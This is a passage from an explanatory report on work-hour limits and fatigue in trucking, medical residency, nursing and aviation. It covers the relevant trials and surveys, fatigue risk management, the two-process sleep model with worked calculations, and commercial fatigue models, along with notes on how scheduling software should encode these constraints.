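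None of the four clocks accounts for the time of day. A program that checks compliance treats Monday's shift and Thursday night's as identical, because each has 11 hours of driving, a break, and ten hours of rest beforehand. But over the week the driver is on shift for 17.5 hours between 2 and 6 a.m., when alertness is lowest, and three rests in a row include no time between midnight and 6 a.m.

The greater danger is that the driver works through the night while his body clock, which cannot shift two and a half hours a day, is still set for sleep. Lack of sleep may be a smaller problem. In one laboratory study, people slept 8.4 hours at night but only 6.4 when they had to sleep by day. If he slept 6.4 hours in each 21.5-hour cycle, he would average about 7.1 hours per 24, just inside the normal range, although a truck stop is noisier than a laboratory and he also has to eat and wash.

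The field study that found time of day to be the strongest influence on truck drivers' drowsiness included a similar schedule. One group of 20 drivers drove for ten hours at a time, had eight hours off, and started each trip three hours earlier than the last. The study's schedules differed in several ways at once, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of the shifting start times.

The 21.5-hour day is still longer than the 18-hour day allowed until the start of 2004, when drivers could drive for ten hours and rest for eight. Researchers interviewed 1,921 drivers at weigh stations in Pennsylvania and Oregon before and after the change. About a fifth said they now drove more hours a day, while many said they slept more. But the share who reported dozing at the wheel in the past month rose in both states. The surveys had no comparison group of drivers under the old rule, so they cannot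 show why.

Few drivers come near the maximum. A column in the trade magazine FleetOwner, *New HOS pilot programs could give truck drivers more flexibility*, puts the average at 6.5 to 7 hours of driving per cycle. Loading, waiting and traffic take up much of the rest. A scheduler that cuts this idle time will bring real weeks closer to the one in the table.

The other truck and rail rules also let start times move earlier each day. A European driver who drives for nine hours, takes a 45-minute break and rests for 11 hours can start again 20 hours and 45 minutes after the previous start. A separate directive limits night workers in road transport to ten hours of work in each 24-hour period, which slows this change in countries that have not granted exceptions. An American train crew that works for 12 hours and rests for ten can start again 22 hours after the previous start.

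Part 117 does more to stop start times from moving earlier. A pilot who flies one or two flights per duty, always works the maximum and rests for ten hours between duties could report at 06:00 on Monday, 05:00 on Tuesday, and 03:00 and 22:00 on Wednesday. These duties could last up to 13, 12, nine and 11 hours respectively. The next duty, at 19:00 on Thursday, would be the fourth in a row to include time between 02:00 and 05:59. The rule allows only three in a row unless the airline provides at least two hours of rest in a suitable place during each night duty.

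### What strict electronic enforcement changed

Since December 2017, most American trucks whose drivers must keep a duty log have had to carry an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving automatically. Paper logbooks were easy to falsify. The U.S. Department of Transportation had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

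Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested this with data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. The control group was eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, companies with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen.

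The researchers think that because many drivers earn more when they cover more miles, they tried to cover the same distance in less time once they could no longer use paper logs to hide extra hours.

The eight large carriers are an imperfect comparison. Freight was booming in 2018, and small companies had more reason to hurry because they rely more on one-off loads at market prices. The boom affected the large carriers too, so it can explain the result only to the extent that it affected small ones more. According to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*, regulators began enforcing the mandate on April 1, 2018, which left only five months of data. Recorded violations also depend on what inspectors notice, and officers who spent less time on paper logbooks may have caught more speeding.

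The crash figures are harder to interpret. Crashes involving large trucks killed 3,921 people in 2012, so preventing 26 deaths would have reduced the toll by less than 1%, too little to distinguish from normal variation. The devices may therefore have worked even though crashes did not visibly fall. Whether they made roads more dangerous depends on how many crashes fatigue causes compared with speeding, and the National Academies found no reliable estimate for fatigue. The drop in hours violations is large and well supported, and the rise in unsafe driving is plausible, but the net effect on safety is unknown.

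DiGiacomo (2017), a trucker who testified to Congress for an association of more than 8,000 small companies, said electronic logging devices would not significantly improve safety. In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, the researcher Karen Levy reports that many drivers see low pay and long waits at warehouses as the real problems. Those waits count toward the 14-hour limit, and the devices do not shorten them.

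A scheduler can create the same pressure. If it plans 600 miles for a driver with 11 hours left and assumes no traffic, the driver can stay within the hours limit only if he speeds or nothing delays him. A hard constraint on hours works better with realistic travel and loading times and a buffer for delays. The scheduler's records can also be wrong, because the logging device detects when the truck moves but the driver chooses whether to log a stop as work or rest. A driver who logs three hours in a loading queue as time off appears better rested than he is.

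### Two American trials of more flexible rules

The long waits are also a main argument for a change FMCSA plans to test. The Split Duty Period program would let drivers pause the 14-hour clock once per shift for between 30 minutes and three hours. FMCSA's *Pilot Program To Allow Commercial Drivers To Pause Their 14-Hour Driving Window* (2025) says that drivers may spend the pause resting, or doing work other than driving at a pickup or delivery site, which includes waiting there.

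A driver who starts at 06:00 and waits three hours at a warehouse must currently stop driving by 20:00. In the trial, she could drive until 23:00. She would still be limited to 11 hours of driving and need ten hours of rest afterward, and waiting on duty would still count toward her 60- or 70-hour total. But if she got up at 05:00, she would have been awake for 18 hours by then. Researchers have found that being awake for about that long causes impairment similar to a blood alcohol level of 0.05%.

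FMCSA argues that a pause would let drivers rest or sit out heavy traffic and would reduce the pressure to speed, which drivers seem to have done more after the logging mandate. It cites the study of 97 drivers above, in which crashes, near-crashes and similar events became more frequent as the workday grew longer, up to the 14th hour. Breaks reduced these events for the first hour afterward. The agency acknowledges that these data cannot show what happens after a three-hour pause. The data also don't cover a 17th hour.

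Critics worry that companies, rather than drivers, will decide when the clock stops. FMCSA proposed a similar pause in 2019 but dropped it from the 2020 rule after many commenters said that carriers and warehouses would pressure drivers to use it for the companies' benefit. The agency proposed a trial in September 2020 but never started it. That version covered only time off duty, while the new one also covers waiting on duty, when a driver may have to move up in a queue and cannot sleep. Warehouses would also have less reason to load trucks quickly if a three-hour delay no longer reduced the time left for driving. FMCSA says it will record how drivers spend the pause and watch for pressure.

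The second trial, the Flexible Sleeper Berth program, would reduce the minimum for the longer part of a split rest from seven hours in the berth to five, allowing splits of six and four hours or five and five. A driver could then alternate five and a half hours of driving with five hours in the berth until he reached the limit on cumulative hours, and would never have more than five hours at a time to sleep.

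FMCSA's *Pilot Program To Allow Commercial Drivers To Split Sleeper Berth Time* (2025) bases its case for split sleep partly on a laboratory study of 53 healthy people. Over a five-day workweek, people slept 8.4 hours a day when they slept at night, 7.2 when they had two five-hour periods for sleep, and 6.4 when they slept by day. The three groups performed about equally well on mental tests and in a driving simulator. Split sleep seems worse than sleeping through the night but better than sleeping by day, so it might suit the driver in the 21.5-hour example on Thursday. However, five days is a short test, since in other experiments the harm from short sleep became clear only in the second week.

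In contrast to the laboratory research, a 1987 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety linked split sleep in the berth to drivers' deaths, and a 1995 study by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, also found a higher risk of death. FMCSA considers these studies possibly outdated. Drivers who split their sleep may also have had harder schedules already, which would make splitting look more dangerous than it is. But the laboratory results may not apply to working drivers either, because the volunteers slept away from traffic and had no deliveries to make.

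Both programs are close to starting. For the sleeper trial, FMCSA ran a six-week pre-test with nine drivers between April and June 2026. Garner-Bunch's *Rethinking the clock* (2026) reports that the agency published notices on October 6 and 7 about collecting data from participants. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) puts the full launch in 2027. Each trial will follow about 256 drivers for a month under the current rules and three months under the looser ones. The drivers will wear sleep trackers, rate their sleepiness and take a three-minute reaction test every day.

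Following 256 drivers for three months should be enough to detect a modest change in sleep or reaction times, but it will not reveal much about crashes, because it amounts to only 64 years of driving under each new rule. The sleeper trial also excludes carriers with recent enforcement actions or poor safety ratings, where drivers may have less say over when they rest. A scheduler that treats the pause as one more variable would put it wherever it saves the most money, which may not be when the driver is tired.

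## What have limits on doctors' and nurses' hours achieved?

Medicine has better evidence than trucking because hospitals have randomly assigned residents (doctors in training) to different schedules. Studies of truck drivers mostly compare people who differ in more than their hours. Without very long shifts, residents made serious errors less often in one trial and more often in another. The number of patients each resident looked after probably explains much of the difference.

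### What the rules allow

The American limits come mainly from the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits training programs. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) sets out the rules in force:

- **Week:** at most 80 hours, averaged over four weeks. Clinical work done at home and second jobs in medicine count.
- **Shift:** at most 24 hours of scheduled work, plus up to four hours for handing over patients or for teaching.
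- **Rest:** at least 14 hours after a 24-hour shift. Between other shifts, residents "should" have eight hours.
- **Days off:** one in seven, averaged over four weeks.
- **Overnight call in the hospital:** at most every third night, averaged over four weeks.

Limits on average hours leave a scheduler plenty of room. Suppose a resident's call shifts run from 07:00 to 11:00 the next morning and her ordinary shifts last ten hours. In four weeks she can work nine call shifts and six ordinary ones and have four days off. She then works 312 hours, or 78 a week, which leaves two hours a week under the limit for notes she finishes at home. All four days off can come at the end, so she could work 24 days in a row at an average of 91 hours a week. ACGME's reviewers do look at runs of consecutive days, however. If she gets up at 06:00 and doesn't nap, she has been awake for 29 hours when each call shift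 ends.

In September 2026, ACGME proposed changes that would take effect in July 2028. The draft *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) would require the 80-hour average to hold within each rotation, which is a resident's posting to one department. Two weeks of 100 hours in one department followed by two weeks of 50 in another average 75 hours a week, but would break this rule. A program that checks only the four-week average would miss the violation. The draft keeps the 24-hour shift and the four extra hours, but appears to shorten the rest afterward from 14 hours to 12.

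The European Union's limits are much lower. The Working Time Directive caps the average week at 48 hours and requires the 11-hour daily rest in the control-room example. Countries may let hospitals postpone that rest if staff get it back later. Britain has similar rules and lets individuals opt out of the 48-hour cap. In a British study, junior doctors on a 48-hour week made fewer errors than those on a 56-hour week, according to *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*.

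### Shorter shifts with the same workload

In 2004, Landrigan, Czeisler and colleagues reported a randomized trial with intensive care interns at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The traditional schedule had shifts of about 30 hours and weeks of 77 to 81 hours, while the new one had 16-hour shifts and 63-hour weeks.

On the traditional schedule, interns made 21% more serious medication errors (99.7 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 82.5) and 5.6 times as many serious diagnostic errors (18.6 compared with 3.3). A patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day. Later accounts sometimes exaggerate these results. The review that describes the British study applies the 5.6 figure to all medical errors. Interns made 36% more errors on the traditional schedule, so the new schedule reduced errors by about 26%, but Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts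 traces error rates to high numbers* reports a 36% reduction.

The trial covered a single hospital, and it changed shift length and weekly hours together, so it cannot show which mattered more. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* points out that the trial was also too small to show whether long shifts injured more patients. Colleagues catch many errors before patients are harmed, and *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* argues that researchers should keep error counts separate from injuries and deaths.

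In the trial, the researchers held each intern's workload constant, which became important later. When interns work 63 hours instead of about 79, a unit needs roughly a quarter more of them to provide the same cover.

### Trials of flexible hours

ACGME limited interns to 16-hour shifts in 2011. Two trials then tested looser rules, FIRST in 119 surgery programs and iCOMPARE in 63 internal medicine programs. Both randomly assigned whole programs to either the standard rules or flexible ones, which kept the 80-hour week but dropped the limits on shift length.

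*Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements*, a 2025 review by Lark, Airhart and colleagues, reports that patient outcomes under flexible hours were "non-inferior" in both trials. This means the researchers could rule out a worsening larger than a margin chosen in advance. ACGME dropped the 16-hour limit in 2017, partly on this evidence. ACGME commissioned the review to inform its current revision of the requirements, and Karl Bilimoria, one of the review's authors, led the FIRST trial.

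The trials' "non-inferior" results support long shifts less than they may appear to. Surgical residents in the flexible group used the flexibility only once or twice a month, so the two groups worked under similar conditions most of the time. A scheduler that assigned a 28-hour shift every third night would create different conditions from those in the surgical trial. Deaths within 30 days are also an insensitive measure of how fatigue affects residents' work, because nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors can catch a wrong order before it reaches the patient. Lark and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have looked at outcomes more sensitive to fatigue, such as errors in ordering drugs.

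The residents disagreed about flexible hours. Only 13% of surgical residents preferred the standard hours, perhaps because a fixed limit can force them to leave during an operation. In internal medicine, interns with flexible hours were more often dissatisfied with their education than those with standard hours.

The clearest benefit of shorter hours may be to the doctors. After the 2011 limits, residents reported fewer car crashes, needlestick injuries and lapses of attention. A 2023 study that surveyed residents every month found more such incidents as weekly hours and long shifts increased. The risk of crashes was higher among residents who combined long shifts with weeks of more than 80 hours. Both findings rely on self-reports, and people who believe that long shifts are dangerous may remember more incidents, but the direction agrees with laboratory research on sleep loss.

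### When errors rose

In 2013, researchers began the ROSTERS trial to repeat the 2004 experiment on a larger scale, in six pediatric intensive care units. Northwestern University's *Shortened Resident Shifts Didn’t Decrease Errors* (2020) describes how they randomly assigned each unit to start with shifts of 24 to 28 hours or shifts of at most 16 hours. After about a year the units swapped schedules, so each could serve as its own comparison.

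Residents made more serious errors on the shorter shifts, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0 on the long ones. The raw rates differ by 23%, but after statistical adjustment the difference was 53%, with a plausible range of 37% to 72%, according to Physician's Weekly. Independent reviewers identified the errors from patients' charts, so the result does not depend on residents' recollections. Landrigan and Czeisler, who were on the research team, had expected fewer errors on the shorter shifts.

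Tiredness does not explain the increase, because residents on the shorter shifts worked fewer hours a week, slept more and performed better. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reported that these residents also had more patients each. ACGME calls this work compression, meaning the same amount of work done in fewer hours.

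Several findings support the view that workload caused the extra errors. The units with the highest workloads before the trial did worst on the new schedule. Residents in one unit had four or five patients each, while those in another already had ten. Czeisler said adding 25% to a load of ten brings a unit to "a breaking point". According to *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, a set of French recommendations on intensive care staffing, the difference between the schedules disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor. Shorter shifts had also reduced errors in 2004, when the workload stayed the same.

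This is good evidence but not proof. The trial randomized schedules, not workloads, and six units is a small sample for identifying a pattern. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, and doctors may lose information at each one. Handovers and workload rose in the same units, so adjusting for one may remove some of the effect of the other.

The distinction matters to a hospital because hiring more residents reduces each resident's workload but not the number of handovers. The 2004 trial suggests that workload matters more, because errors fell even though shifts became shorter there too, which normally means more handovers. But that trial covered adult patients in one hospital, so the comparison is only rough. A third trial, by Parshuram and colleagues, compared intensive care shifts of 12, 16 and 24 hours and found no difference in harm to patients, as one might expect if the benefits of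 rest and the harms of extra handovers roughly cancel out.

### Nurses, long shifts and nights

The evidence on nurses comes mostly from surveys and employment records. Much of it appears in *The impact of staff fatigue on patient safety*, an April 2025 report by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety risks in English healthcare.

Nurses who work 12 hours or more report poorer care, more tasks left undone and more burnout than those on eight-hour shifts. Other studies find benefits, but their methods are too weak to support firm conclusions. Many nurses like long shifts because they can work fewer days a week and spend less on travel and childcare. But a 12-hour shift with a commute of an hour or more each way takes 14 to 15 hours. One ward nurse told HSSIB that she goes to bed between 22:30 and 23:00 and sets her alarm for 05:00.

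A quick return is a short gap between shifts, usually less than 11 hours. The 11-hour rule forbids it but still allows a day shift soon after a night shift, which is also hard on staff. In a survey of 2,347 midwives, 75% said their rosters had them start a day shift within 24 hours of finishing a night shift. A midwife who leaves at 08:00 and returns at 07:00 the next day has had 23 hours off, but she has to sleep in the daytime and again that night, with her body clock unsettled. A scheduler needs a separate constraint to prevent this, such as two nights off after the last night shift.

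*Organisational-level risk and health-promoting factors within the healthcare sector*, a systematic review, found that working several nights in a row is associated with exhaustion, sick leave and premature birth, although some of the studies it covers on night and shift work found no association with poor health. HSSIB found staff who had worked six or seven nights in a row, despite British guidance that doctors should rest after four. The French panel suggests no more than four night shifts a month for intensive care doctors. That limit rests on expert opinion and would be hard to meet in a small unit, because covering 30 nights with one doctor a night would take eight doctors.

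### When managers can dismiss the warning

English hospitals already have roster software that checks rest periods and flags breaches of the working-time rules. HSSIB found that managers could override these warnings. A later review showed that one person had worked 70 hours in seven days with a manager's approval. Staff could also take extra shifts through an agency, in another department or at another hospital, and their own managers could not see these in the roster system. One trust (an organization that runs hospitals) did not record whether on-call consultants came in. An anaesthetist recalled working 22 hours out of 24 without a break.

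Nobody knows how often staff fatigue harms patients. One trust asked about fatigue on its incident forms. Staff thought it had contributed to 4.7% of the 28,629 incidents they reported, while investigators thought it had contributed to 1.3%. Neither figure is reliable, because most of the staff and investigators had no training in recognizing fatigue. In another trust, 58% of the 577 night workers who answered a survey said they had briefly fallen asleep on shift, though tired staff may have been more likely to respond.

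Fatigue can cause a double check to fail. In a case HSSIB describes, a young patient received the wrong chemotherapy after two members of staff had checked it. Both were 8 hours and 40 minutes into a 12.5-hour shift and short of sleep. Hospitals use double checks because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, but their errors are less independent when both are tired from working the same hours. A scheduler could stagger shifts so that one of the two has started more recently.

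In April 2026, the government accepted HSSIB's recommendation to review the fatigue data it already collects. According to HSSIB, the NHS Staff Council, which brings together employers and unions, planned to publish a definition of fatigue for healthcare by the end of September.

### What Finnish hospitals learned from scheduling software

Finnish researchers have studied two additions to hospital scheduling software. One lets employees propose their own shifts. The other rates a planned roster against recommendations for healthy shift work, so the ward head can see problems before publishing the roster.

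Letting staff help choose their hours had mixed effects. In a 2021 study of 2,427 public employees, those who used participatory scheduling software felt more in control of their hours, slept better and rated their ability to work more highly, but their psychological distress, general health and conflicts between work and family did not improve. *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems*, by Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues, summarizes these findings from *The Effect of Using Participatory Working Time Scheduling Software on Employee Well-Being*, by Shiri, Karhula and colleagues.

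A larger study, *The Time-Varying Effect of Participatory Shift Scheduling on Working Hour Characteristics* (Turunen, Karhula and colleagues, 2022), used records from 16,557 employees to compare changes over time in hospital wards that adopted the software with changes in wards that did not. It found that letting staff choose their shifts led to more long shifts and more weekend work. English nurses give a plausible reason, which is that working long shifts gives them more whole days off. A scheduler that uses staff preferences in place of limits may therefore produce rosters that staff like but that tire them.

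The health ratings look more promising. *The association between the use of shift schedule evaluation tool* followed healthcare workers for four years. Where ward heads used the ratings, employees got more of the shifts they asked for and had fewer sprains and similar injuries. Among those under 40, quick returns, short recoveries after night shifts and long runs of workdays also became less common. The benefits were greater in city services than in hospital districts, and ward heads in the cities spent more than three times as long using the tool. The wards were not randomly assigned, so more careful managers may have been both more likely to use the tool and better at preventing injuries. Even if the tool helped, its benefits depended on managers having the time and freedom to act on the ratings.

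### Hours, patients and handovers in one schedule

To illustrate the lesson of ROSTERS, suppose seven residents cover an intensive care unit with 18 patients, and three are on duty at all times, each caring for six patients. That takes 3 × 168 = 504 resident-hours a week. The seven residents can supply 560 hours if each works 80.

The hospital then lowers the cap to 64 hours and hires nobody. The residents can now supply only 448 hours, 56 too few. If the scheduler has a hard limit on hours but none on patients per resident, it can still issue a roster by leaving only two residents on duty for eight hours every night (56 hours a week), with nine patients each. The residents are better rested, but their workload is 50% higher during those hours, when alertness is lowest.

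To prevent this, the scheduler needs a second hard constraint. Let on(w, t) equal 1 if resident w is on duty in hour t, and let P(t) be the number of patients expected. For every hour t,

6 × Σ on(w, t) ≥ P(t)

where the sum runs over all residents. With seven residents and a 64-hour cap, the problem is now infeasible, and the hospital learns that it is short of staff before the night shift does. An eighth resident brings the supply to 512 hours, just enough if nobody is ever ill. A ninth provides a buffer: when one is away, the other eight can still cover the week.

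ACGME's common rules set numerical limits on hours but not on patients. They require "manageable patient care responsibilities" and leave the details to each specialty. A programmer who codes only the numerical limits will therefore leave out patient load, which seems to have mattered most in ROSTERS.

If the hospital cannot hire, it has to accept fewer patients, bring in other qualified staff or override one of the limits. A representative of England's care regulator warned HSSIB against enforcing hours limits too soon: "If you haven't got the staff, it's almost worse than having fatigued staff." That is a good reason to lower a cap only as fast as a hospital can recruit, but a weaker reason to have no cap, because the shortage then stays hidden as long as some staff agree to work longer.

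Extra staff do not reduce the number of handovers, so handovers need separate treatment. The 18 patients change hands 126 times a week with 24-hour shifts, 189 times with 16-hour shifts and 252 times with 12-hour shifts. A scheduler can limit the harm by planning a paid overlap at each change, giving patients back to a resident who already knows them, and staggering start times so that the three residents never all leave at once.

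## How do fatigue risk management and fatigue models judge a roster?

A hospital can meet its limits on hours and patients and still have night-shift staff who slept only four hours. A fatigue risk management system is supposed to detect this and lead to a better roster. Many of these systems use a fatigue model, which predicts alertness mathematically from sleep, time awake and time of day. A fatigue model can distinguish a day shift from a night shift of the same length, which the American truck rules cannot do, but the accuracy of its predictions is limited by the quality of its sleep data.

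### From prediction to correction

ICAO's manual on fatigue, Document 9966, tells airlines to look for fatigue in three ways. Predictive methods examine the roster before anyone works it, proactive methods measure how tired people are during normal operations, and reactive methods look for fatigue in past incidents.

Suppose an airline wants pilots to report at 05:00 and make four flights. Its fatigue model predicts poor alertness on the last landing. The airline asks some crews to wear sleep trackers and rate their sleepiness, and finds that they slept about five hours. It moves the report time to 06:30 and measures again. If the crews now go to bed later and still sleep only five hours, the change has failed and the airline has to try something else, such as removing the fourth flight. In *Fatigue Risk Management Systems*, Britain's rail regulator, the ORR, likewise asks employers to keep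 adjusting their controls based on what they learn from their own operations and staff.

An airline can also use this process to get permission to exceed the standard limits. Part 117, the American rule for passenger pilots, allows this if the Federal Aviation Administration approves a fatigue risk management system that provides at least an equivalent level of safety. Accidents are too rare to prove equivalence directly, so the airline has to compare crews' sleep, reaction times and sleepiness on the proposed flights with those on flights within the limits.

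Fatigue risk management depends on workers reporting their fatigue. The employer has to provide enough time to sleep, and workers have to use it and say when they have slept badly. Workers who expect to be punished for reporting fatigue will stay silent, and the employer may then mistake the lack of reports for a lack of fatigue.

### Do these systems reduce fatigue?

Sprajcer, Thomas and colleagues (2021) reviewed 231 documents in *How effective are Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)?* and found only five evaluations of a whole system or program. Only two of those covered risk assessment, which the reviewers consider the core of an FRMS.

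- **Firefighters:** Australian researchers randomly assigned fire stations to a fatigue program or to no program. Firefighters in the program reported better sleep and less daytime sleepiness.
- **Nurses:** Intensive care nurses reported less fatigue after their unit introduced a system.
- **Drivers:** Professional drivers in Canada and the United States slept better, by their own account and according to wrist monitors, and had fewer safety events such as near misses.
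- **Pilots:** A comparison of 80 long-haul flights found that those run under a fatigue risk management system were as safe as those run under standard rules, judged by crews' sleep, test performance and sleepiness.
- **Transport companies:** In interviews at 12 organizations, between two and six reported each benefit, such as better morale or fewer accidents.

Only the firefighters' results come from a randomized trial, but they rest on self-reports. The nurses and drivers had no comparison group, so other changes at work may explain their improvement. The 80 flights provide some evidence about the two sets of procedures, but they are far too few to draw conclusions about crashes.

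Sprajcer and colleagues still think whole systems probably work, because studies of their parts, such as training and roster assessment, mostly show benefits. This is plausible, but a company that buys software and trains its staff may keep a profitable roster even when the data show a problem.

Later research has not settled the question. La Trobe University's *Rapid review on evidence of managing the risks associated with fatigue* (2024) found that 43 of 70 studies of measures against fatigue reported a benefit, including 12 of 19 randomized trials. But the measures ranged from brighter lighting to exercise. The review also identified six tools for assessing and managing fatigue risk in organizations, but found none of them in a study that tested an intervention. *Seafarer fatigue*, a review of research on ships' crews, found that the strongest evidence linked organizational support to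 lower fatigue but did not show that any particular shipboard program works.

Fatigue risk management systems may become mere paperwork. Some companies use the name for ordinary hours limits with a training course added. Sprajcer and colleagues warn that small companies may gain longer hours without the means to manage the risk, which would amount to deregulation. They also warn that regulators may lack the trained inspectors to discourage "cheating". *Healthcare staff fatigue* notes that the flexibility of such systems may appeal to health services that are already short of staff.

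The danger is greater with automated scheduling because once an airline enters a longer duty limit, the software will apply it to every roster, even if the airline has stopped measuring its crews' fatigue. An approval that expires unless the airline supplies fresh data would prevent this.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Most fatigue models build on the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély introduced in 1982. In *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, Borbély (2022) recounts how experiments with sleep-deprived people supported it. Slow brain waves are strongest at the start of sleep and then fade exponentially, which suggests that sleep reduces something that builds up during the day.

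The first process is this build-up, called sleep pressure. It runs from 0 to 1 and is written H. While a person is awake, it rises toward 1. If it starts at H₀, then after t hours awake it is

H = 1 − (1 − H₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

During sleep, it falls toward 0. After t hours of sleep it is

H = H₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

The numbers 18.2 and 4.2 are time constants in hours. After 18.2 hours awake, sleep pressure has risen about 63% of the way to its ceiling. Sleep removes about 63% of the pressure in 4.2 hours, which is why eight hours of sleep are enough to recover from sixteen hours awake.

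The second process is the circadian rhythm, which the model represents as a 24-hour wave. Yin, Julius and Wen (2021), in *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment*, calculate sleepiness by subtracting the wave, scaled by 0.1333, from sleep pressure. If alertness is lowest at 04:00 and highest at 16:00, and c is the time on a 24-hour clock, then

sleepiness = H − 0.1333 × cos(2π × (c − 16)/24)

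The body clock lowers sleepiness by 0.13 at 16:00, when the cosine is 1, and raises it by 0.13 at 04:00, when the cosine is −1. In this version of the model, people fall asleep spontaneously when sleepiness reaches 0.67 and wake when it drops to 0.17.

### A normal day and two cycles of the trucker's

If someone sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00 every night, her sleep pressure must return to the same value each morning. The equations give only one such value, about 0.093. After 16 hours awake, her sleep pressure reaches 1 − 0.907 × 0.415 = 0.623. Eight hours of sleep multiply that by 0.149, returning it to 0.093.

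| Time | Hours awake | Sleep pressure | Effect of body clock | Sleepiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | 0 | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.19 |
| 15:00 | 8 | 0.42 | −0.13 | 0.29 |
| 23:00 | 16 | 0.62 | +0.03 | 0.66 |
| 04:00, if still awake | 21 | 0.71 | +0.13 | 0.85 |

The figures are rounded, so the columns do not always add up exactly. Her sleepiness is close to both thresholds when she goes to bed and when she gets up, so the model fits an ordinary day well. It also explains why the afternoon feels easier than her hours awake would suggest.

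The truck driver whose legal cycle lasts 21.5 hours works from 06:00 to 17:30 on Monday, from 03:30 to 15:00 on Tuesday and from 01:00 to 12:30 on Wednesday. He gets up half an hour before each shift, and his sleep pressure at 05:30 on Monday is the normal 0.093.

How tired he becomes depends on when he falls asleep. One assumption is that he takes an hour and a half to eat, wash and settle down, and then sleeps for eight hours. The other is that he falls asleep only when his sleepiness reaches 0.67, the model's threshold for sleep. Under the second assumption, his sleepiness on Monday is 0.47 at 19:00 and reaches 0.67 at about 22:40. His alarm goes off at 03:00, so he gets four hours and 20 minutes of sleep. On Tuesday he falls asleep at about 20:50 and gets three hours and 40 minutes.

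| Time | Sleepiness with 8 hours of sleep per rest | Sleepiness if he falls asleep at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 17:30, end of first shift | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Tue 03:30, start of second shift | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Tue 15:00, end of second shift | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Wed 04:00, during third shift | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Wed 12:30, end of third shift | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Both columns describe the same roster and differ only in an assumption about the driver's sleep. In the first column, at 04:00 on Wednesday, he is about as sleepy as the woman with the normal day is at 17:45. In the second, he is as sleepy as she is at about 21:10, and he still has eight and a half hours of his shift left.

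His real sleep is probably somewhere in between. *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation* (Skeldon and Dijk, 2025) explains that a person between the two thresholds can be either asleep or awake, so people can fall asleep before they reach the upper one. But he may not get eight hours of sleep if he lies down at 16:30 on Tuesday, near the daily peak of alertness.

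### Where the simple model falls short

The two-process equations underestimate the harm from many short nights. If the woman cuts her sleep to six hours, her sleep pressure on waking rises from 0.093 to 0.149 on the first morning and 0.164 on the second, then levels off at 0.165. In the two-week laboratory study of short nights, people's sleepiness ratings leveled off in a similar way, but their test results kept getting worse. The equations therefore describe people's sleepiness more accurately than their performance.

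The model may also give too little weight to night work. The body clock can add at most 0.13 to sleepiness, while sleep pressure varies by more than 0.5 on a normal day. But in the field study of truck drivers described earlier, time of day had the strongest influence on drowsiness. Skeldon and Dijk say the original researchers chose the thresholds and the size of the body-clock wave to reproduce human sleep patterns, and that nobody has yet found a physical measurement that corresponds to them. Published versions also differ, and *Mathematical models for sleep-wake dynamics* (2013) scales the wave by 0.10 in its examples rather than 0.1333.

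According to Yin and colleagues, the time constants of 18.2 and 4.2 hours come from a study of eight healthy people, though a more recent study gave compatible values. Constants from such a small sample can describe a typical sleeper but not how much workers differ from one another.

### Three commercial models

Commercial models add features to the basic equations. Transport Canada (2007) distinguishes one-step models, which start from measured sleep, from two-step models, which first estimate sleep from the roster. Two-step models suit scheduling software because it draws up rosters before the workers' sleep can be measured, but the estimate adds a source of error.

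**SAFTE-FAST** began as a tool for the US military. It gives an effectiveness score from 0 to 100. It treats sleep as a reservoir that empties while a person is awake and fills during sleep, then adjusts for time of day and for grogginess after waking. Eight hours of lost sleep lower the reservoir to 75%. Unlike the simple equations, SAFTE-FAST predicts continued decline over a week of short nights. For someone sleeping four hours a night, the predicted score at 16:00 is 90 after one day, 84 after two and 72 after seven. It gives a score of 70 to a rested person who has been awake for 21 hours at 04:00, and its developers equate that score with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%.

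**FAID**, an Australian model, calculates a fatigue score directly from hours of work. The score depends on the length and timing of each shift and break, the employee's work over the past seven days and how much recovery is biologically possible. Higher scores mean more fatigue. A week of nine-to-five days scores about 40, and a week of night shifts from 23:00 to 07:00 scores about 80.

Boeing and its former subsidiary Jeppesen designed the **Boeing Alertness Model** for airline crew scheduling. It adds grogginess after waking to the two-process model, predicts when crews will sleep, and scores alertness from 0 to 10,000 (most alert). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency used it with SAFTE-FAST to examine Europe's duty rules and concluded that limits on hours are necessary but do not control fatigue well enough, especially at night.

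A scheduler that switches between these models therefore needs a new threshold. A roster that scores 80 is fairly good in SAFTE-FAST but poor in FAID.

### Freight trains and the SAFTE score

The best-known test of a fatigue model against accidents is *Validation and Calibration of a Fatigue Assessment Tool for Railroad Work Schedules* (Hursh, Raslear and colleagues, 2006), which used records from five American freight railroads. The study collected the 30-day work histories of crews in about 400 accidents caused by human error and about 1,000 caused by faults in track or equipment. A valid fatigue model should predict the human-error accidents but not the others.

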